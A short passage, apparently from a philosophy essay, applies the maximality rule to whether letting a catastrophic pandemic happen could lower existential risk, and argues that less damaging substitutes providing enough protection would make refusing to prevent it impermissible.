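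These substitutes probably wouldn't frighten people as much as 100 million deaths would. But they also do much less damage to trust and institutions, so they could be worth more even if people learned less from them. They could even settle the choice about the pandemic under the maximality rule. If they provided a little over a third of the protection that the pandemic would bring in the good case, the pandemic would add less protection. It would then raise existential risk on average even at a 30% chance of the bad case, and refusing to prevent it would no longer be permissible. For someone whose range of probabilities for the bad case went down to 10%, the substitutes would need to provide more than four-fifths of that protection.
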